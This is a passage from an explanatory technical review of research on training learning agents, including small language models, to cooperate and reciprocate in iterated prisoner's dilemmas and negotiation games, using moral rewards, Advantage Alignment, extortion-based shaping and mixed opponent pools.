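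But the cooperative agents were easy to exploit. Against greedy agents they earned 17.5 points per round, while the greedy agents earned 50.6. An agent trained on summed rewards has little reason to retaliate. Suppose the other player has the winning hand and claims all ten coins. If the agent claims nothing, the two players earn 100 points in total. If it also claims all ten, they earn 55. Claiming nothing therefore maximizes the total, even if the other player never concedes anything in return.

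The agents did worse than this reasoning predicts. A player who claims all ten coins whenever it has the winning hand should average 25 points against a greedy partner, so these agents must sometimes have claimed less. The greedy agents earned only 0.7 points more than a cooperator earns with another cooperator, while their partners earned 32 points less.

### Rewarding moral behaviour

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) compared a reward equal to the sum of both players' payoffs with one that penalizes betraying a cooperator. They trained Gemma-2-2B with PPO on an iterated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, mainly against a tit-for-tat program or a second learning model. The table shows what the model learned against tit-for-tat, over five runs for each reward.

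| Reward | Definition | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Own points | Defects |
| Utilitarian | Both players' points | Cooperates |
| Deontological | −3 for defecting after the other player has cooperated | Almost never defects after cooperation |
| Selfish and deontological | Own points, with the same penalty | Avoids defecting after cooperation, but cooperates only about half the time overall |

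The selfish model defected against tit-for-tat apparently because its training gave it no credit for later rounds. Tennant and colleagues rewarded each move with the payoff from that round alone, so defecting always gained a point, however reliably the opponent retaliated. Tran and Yu's pricing models also undercut a tit-for-tat rival when they got no credit for later profits. With Tennant and colleagues' payoffs, cooperating is the best reply to tit-for-tat if the next round counts at least a third as much as the current one, and naive learners in other experiments did cooperate with tit-for-tat. The selfish runs therefore show what happens when a learner ignores the future, which is a simpler problem than two far-sighted learners making each other greedy.

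The combined reward works even for such a short-sighted learner. Defecting gains 1 point in any round, but it incurs a 3-point penalty only if the other player cooperated in the previous round. The best strategy is therefore tit-for-tat, which means copying the other player's previous move. This may explain why the model cooperated only half the time. Each training episode started from a random record of the previous round, and two tit-for-tat players who start that way cooperate in half of all rounds on average.

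In later tests that renamed the moves and used a random opponent, the utilitarian model cooperated almost regardless of the opponent's last move. The deontological model nearly always cooperated after the opponent cooperated, but mostly defected after a defection. It should therefore be harder to exploit, although these tests didn't include a greedy opponent. The deontological rule is also easier to apply because it requires only the other player's last move, while the utilitarian model's summed reward requires the other player's payoff.

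Tennant and colleagues also trained some models on a selfish reward for 500 episodes, then on a moral reward for another 500. These models partly unlearned their selfish play during training, and in later tests they behaved much like models that had received moral rewards throughout. But what the models learned was partly tied to the two move names used in training, since their behaviour changed when the researchers swapped the names' meanings.

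In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) trained larger models with moral rewards. The largest, with 27 billion parameters, already cooperated with a tit-for-tat opponent in more than 95% of rounds, so there was almost no defection for the rewards to correct.

### Making concern for the other player conditional

Advantage Alignment, the method that Duque and colleagues introduced for small networks, leaves each player's reward alone and changes the update. In place of a player's own advantage $A^1_t$, the credit for its move in round $t$ is

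$$A^1_t + w_t A^2_t, \qquad \text{where } w_t = \beta\gamma \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^1_k.$$

Here $A^2_t$ is the other player's advantage in the same round, and $w_t$ is its weight in the update. Naive training sets this weight to 0. Training on summed rewards sets it to 1, whatever the other player has done. Advantage Alignment computes it by adding up the learner's own advantages from earlier rounds, counting recent ones more, so the weight is positive if the learner has been doing better than expected and negative if it has been doing worse. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect.

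Suppose $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and one round has already been played. Defecting in the current round has an advantage of +2 for the learner and −3 for the other player. If the learner's advantage in the earlier round was +1, the weight is 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81, and the credit for defecting is 2 − 0.81 × 3 = −0.43. If the earlier advantage was −1, the weight is −0.81 and the credit is 2 + 2.43 = 4.43. The table adds a cooperative move with the opposite advantages.

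| Move | Naive credit | Credit after an earlier +1 | Credit after an earlier −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | +2 | −0.43 | +4.43 |
| Cooperate | −2 | +0.43 | −4.43 |

Naive training would reinforce defection whether the other agent had treated the learner well or badly. Advantage Alignment discourages defection after good treatment and strongly reinforces it after bad treatment, so the learner becomes more reciprocal.

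Duque and colleagues derived the formula from the learner's own interest. They assume that the other player also learns to maximize its reward, and that it chooses a move more often the more reward it expects from that move. Suppose the other player's move in round three helped the learner. The learner can encourage more such moves by treating the other player well in rounds four and five. If the move harmed the learner, the learner benefits from making it turn out badly for the other player. Adding up these effects over all earlier rounds gives the weight $w_t$.

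The first round has no history, so the weight is zero and the update is the same as in naive training. Training therefore reinforces an opening cooperative move only if the other player's later responses bring the agent more reward than it gave up by cooperating.

Duque and colleagues also prove that the extra term averages zero when both players are already at a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, so the term can't lead two players out of it once both always defect. It has to act earlier, while the players still try different moves and respond to each other.

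Duque and colleagues found that small recurrent networks trained with Advantage Alignment learned to play much like tit-for-tat in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. LOLA had achieved this years earlier, but the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models. Advantage Alignment changes only the number that multiplies each ordinary gradient.

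### Results with language models

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B with Advantage Alignment, using eight seeds for each of their three games. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with one another and with a program that always cooperated. Against a program that always defected, they lost only the first round.

They then compared the three kinds of trained agent in Trust-and-Split. Each cell shows the row agent's average points per round.

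| Agent | Against greedy agents | Against summed-reward agents | Against Advantage Alignment agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| Summed-reward | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

Advantage Alignment agents earn only about a point less against greedy opponents than greedy agents do. When paired with each other, they earn 14 points more than greedy pairs. For a developer choosing between the two, the payoffs in the table form a stag hunt, because greed does slightly better against greedy agents but Advantage Alignment does much better against its own kind. On these averages, Advantage Alignment is the better choice if more than about one opponent in ten also uses it. The comparison is also biased towards greed, because the greedy agents had stopped learning. In an experiment by Piche and colleagues, a naive learner trained against a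 frozen Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate.

Two of the eight runs behind the 41.6 average ended with greedy agents. If those two earned 27.5, the other six averaged about 46. The two failed runs may also explain why Advantage Alignment agents seem to take advantage of summed-reward agents, earning 44.9 to their partners' 37.1. If the agents from the failed runs behaved like ordinary greedy ones, the six successful agents and their partners all earned about 43.

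In Split No-Comm, where the players divide hats, books and balls without messages, some exploitation probably remains even with the failed runs excluded. The Advantage Alignment agents averaged 134 points against a program that always cooperated, while the program averaged 102.7. Tit-for-tat would never exploit such a partner. The agents earned 109.8 with each other, about 86% of the maximum, compared with 82.5 for greedy pairs. Against a greedy program, the agents earned 82.0 and the program that always cooperated earned 68.3.

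Instructions worked less well than training. Piche and colleagues told a model, without further training, to play tit-for-tat and explained what cooperation and defection meant in each game. It followed the strategy reasonably well in the iterated prisoner's dilemma but didn't cooperate reliably in the splitting games.

### Which parts of the method mattered

The full method also compares games that start from the same random seed, and in half of the games it draws the opponent from a buffer of the model's earlier versions. The main naive runs had no such buffer. Piche and colleagues removed one component of the method at a time and ran each variant with three seeds.

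| Version | IPD | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No buffer of earlier versions | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No comparison within seed groups | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No Advantage Alignment term ($\beta = 0$) | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Without the Advantage Alignment term, all the agents became greedy in all three games, even though half of their opponents were earlier versions of themselves. These opponents didn't preserve reciprocity, probably because the early versions of a weakly reciprocal model don't punish greed and the later ones are greedy. In theory, they could have preserved it, as slow learners do in a population.

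The buffer did matter in Split No-Comm when the researchers combined it with Advantage Alignment. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment but no buffer earned about as much as greedy ones. Advantage Alignment was therefore necessary in these experiments, but in Split No-Comm it was not enough without the buffer.

The low score for Trust-and-Split without seed groups is close to the greedy payoff but has a different cause. Piche and colleagues report that learning stalled and the model stayed near its original behaviour. Random variation in the hands presumably hid the effect of the moves. Removing the groups made no difference in the IPD because it has no random conditions to hold constant.

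Piche and colleagues tried $\beta$ values of 0.5, 1 and 2 and kept the smallest that reliably avoided greedy play, which differed between games. The update is nearly naive if $\beta$ is too small, but if it is too large, the extra term can outweigh the learner's own reward. When the learner has been doing badly, the weight on the other player's advantage is negative, so actions with a negative advantage for the other player get positive credit. Training can then reinforce behaviour that hurts both players.

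The failures seem to be at least partly technical. In the unsuccessful runs, the probabilities the model assigned to its words during play came to differ from those the training software computed for the same words. This produced bad updates, and the model began to break the required format. Piche and colleagues also tried Olmo 3 7B, another open model, on Trust-and-Split with the settings they used for Qwen. All three runs broke down after about 400 steps, with increasingly random and malformed output. Better settings might fix this, but so far all the successful language-model results come from the Qwen-2.5 family.

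Training with Advantage Alignment requires the other player's advantages, and therefore its rewards. These are easy to get in self-play, where one developer runs both sides, but two competing companies would have to share or estimate them. Once trained, the agent uses only its own observations to play.

All of these language-model games had two players. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for larger groups, which adds up the other agents' advantages. But the weight in that formula depends only on the learner's own past advantages, so it is the same for every other agent. If one agent treats the learner badly, the extra term favours moves that hurt all the other agents. To punish only the agent responsible, the learner would need some way to identify it.

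### From extortion to cooperation

Another way to stop rewarding greed is to change who the learner trains with. Meulemans and colleagues found that extortion can be a first step toward cooperation. In their iterated prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. They mixed naive learners with learning-aware agents, which remember many games in a row and get credit for how their moves change a naive learner's later play.

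An extortionist makes cooperation worthwhile for its partner but keeps most of the gain. Suppose cooperating takes 1 point from the player who does it and gives the other player 2. The extortionist cooperates 60% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. The partner then averages 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 points per round by always cooperating and 0 by always defecting, so a naive learner should learn to cooperate. Once it does, the extortionist averages 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 points per round, more than the 1 point it would get from full mutual cooperation.

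When two such extortionists meet, neither starts cooperating and both earn nothing. But extortion gives each player the reciprocity that naive learners usually lack. Each has a degree of reciprocity of 0.6, above this game's threshold of 0.5, so by Wolfe and Plotkin's formula the gradient of each player's own reward favours more cooperation.

Meulemans and colleagues observed this sequence with exact gradients. Learning-aware agents that started from pure defection learned to extort naive learners. When two of these extortionists then trained against each other, both began to cooperate. Agents also learned to cooperate when they trained with a mixture of naive and learning-aware partners from the start.

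Agents with a learning-aware update rule stayed in mutual defection when they were grouped only with each other. Without naive learners in the group, they couldn't observe a partner's behaviour changing from game to game, so their gradients contained no information about how defection or retaliation would affect a partner's future strategy.

Applying the idea to neural networks requires weighting the current game correctly against later ones. A naive learner updates on a whole batch of games, so one move in one game has only a tiny effect on what it learns, but that effect carries into every later game of the batch. Meulemans and colleagues' method averages the later rewards over all these games and then adds up the effects of all the moves. Under two alternatives that gave the current game too much weight, the whole group ended up defecting.

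They also tested the method in a game where two players pick apples that grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river. Each player would rather pick apples while the other cleans, and each can freeze the other for a while. Learning-aware agents trained in a mixed group divided the cleaning more fairly than agents trained by other methods, and froze each other less often.

### Ordinary training in a mixed pool

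Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that the special update isn't needed. They used the same payoffs as Meulemans and colleagues, and small recurrent networks that could remember a whole 100-round game. Each network played half of its games against another learner and half against simple programs. Each program's strategy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The networks weren't told who they were playing.

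One group of networks learned to cooperate with each other even though their training was fully naive. Each network was trained to increase only its own reward, using a standard policy-gradient method called A2C, and treated the others as part of the environment. A second group also learned to cooperate, using a method that predicts how the game will continue and plans 15 rounds ahead.

The learners ended in mutual defection without the random programs, and also when the researchers kept the programs but told each learner who its opponent was. A learner with that information can store one reply for each program and a separate one for fellow learners, so it doesn't need to work out how its opponent behaves during a game. The learners cooperated only when they had to work this out as they played.

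This helps because a network can score well against the whole pool only by identifying which kind of program it is playing and adjusting during the game. The programs choose their strategies at random, so most of them give a partner no reason to cooperate. If they looked only at the partner's last move, about one in eight would reciprocate strongly enough to make cooperating the higher-scoring choice. A network that learns to adjust to these differences also responds to pressure from other learners, so they can extort it.

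Weis and colleagues tested this explanation in stages. They first trained a network only against the random programs, and it learned to find good replies during a game. They then froze that network and trained a new one against it, which learned to extort it. Finally, they trained two extorting networks against each other, and both cooperated more as a game went on and from one update to the next. Adapting within a game thus served the same purpose as the naive learners in the work of Meulemans and colleagues.

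The last stage was less reliable with A2C, where two extortionists moved towards cooperation at first but in some runs later fell back into defection. Results in the mixed pool were steadier, and agents cooperated under both training methods over ten seeds. But the researchers searched for good A2C settings in each experiment, so it's unclear how well the result would hold with settings chosen in advance.

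These networks had a hidden state of only 128 numbers and chose between two moves. Weis and colleagues see a reason to expect the approach to scale in the fact that language models already adapt to what they read. But adapting to a text is different from responding to an opponent in ways that earn more reward, and the small language models in earlier experiments often responded weakly to a partner's defection. Such models might need training against varied opponents before an opponent could extort them into cooperating.

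### Learning the update rule

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, used training to find the update rule itself. A small network takes the record of each 20-round match as input and outputs how much to change the player's probability of cooperating in each situation. They trained this rule, called DUOS, over many sequences of 100 matches against copies of itself, naive learners, and programs that almost always cooperated or almost always defected. Later in training, they added opponents that had learned to exploit the rule.

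In an iterated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, two DUOS players cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over 50 matches and in 99.8% near the end. When DUOS played a naive learner, the naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds by the end and DUOS in only 16.4%. At those rates, the naive learner earns about 0.6 points per round, less than the 1 point it could guarantee by always defecting.

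DUOS got this result by changing its strategy over time. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS using its final strategy from the beginning, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds.

The cooperation between copies is weaker evidence that selfish learning can solve the problem. When DUOS trained against itself, Lee and colleagues gave each copy the average of their two rewards, which has the same effect as giving each the sum. Part of the training therefore rewarded cooperation directly. After training, a DUOS player sees only its own rewards and both players' moves, but it learned its rule partly from shared rewards.

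The approach has also not gone far beyond simple games. In the Coin Game, the learned rule became little more than an ordinary policy gradient and came third of five methods. Lee and colleagues left Advantage Alignment out of their comparisons because it failed their reproduction test, even with the original settings. That failure and the failed runs in Piche and colleagues' experiments suggest that Advantage Alignment is hard to get working.

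### Does the algorithm have to change?

Weis and colleagues show that cooperation doesn't always require a new update rule, at least for small networks in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Wolfe and Plotkin's results from populations with varied learning rates support this, since every learner followed its own payoff gradient. But language models trained against their own earlier versions cooperated only when Piche and colleagues changed the update rule.

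The opponents may partly explain why the two results differ. Earlier versions of one model vary little, and perhaps hardly any of them punish greed. Random programs vary much more, and some of them reward cooperation. The games also differed in length. In a game of 100 rounds, a player can spend several rounds finding out how its partner reacts and still benefit from what it learns, whereas the same test uses up much of a ten-round game.

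Varying a language model's opponents may not be enough, because what the model learns depends on which responses those opponents give it a chance to practise. Tran and Yu's main pricing model learned to match price cuts by playing against a cheater, but not by playing against a tit-for-tat program, which never cuts first. A useful pool would therefore need opponents that defect first as well as opponents that punish defection.

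To settle the matter, researchers would need to train a language model naively in the kind of pool that Weis and colleagues used, with other learners and random programs and no indication of which is which. If the model learned to cooperate, developers could avoid greed by choosing training partners, without access to anyone else's rewards. If it turned greedy even in long games, the case for changing the update would be much stronger.

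For now, the argument for changing only the opponents is strongest in games where opponents are easy to program. A random IPD strategy can be specified with five numbers. But in Trust-and-Split, a partner has to send believable messages and interpret the replies, and Piche and colleagues trained even their cooperative and greedy test opponents because they couldn't program them by hand. A varied pool of opponents for such a game would have to consist largely of language models, and researchers would first have to get some of them to reciprocate.
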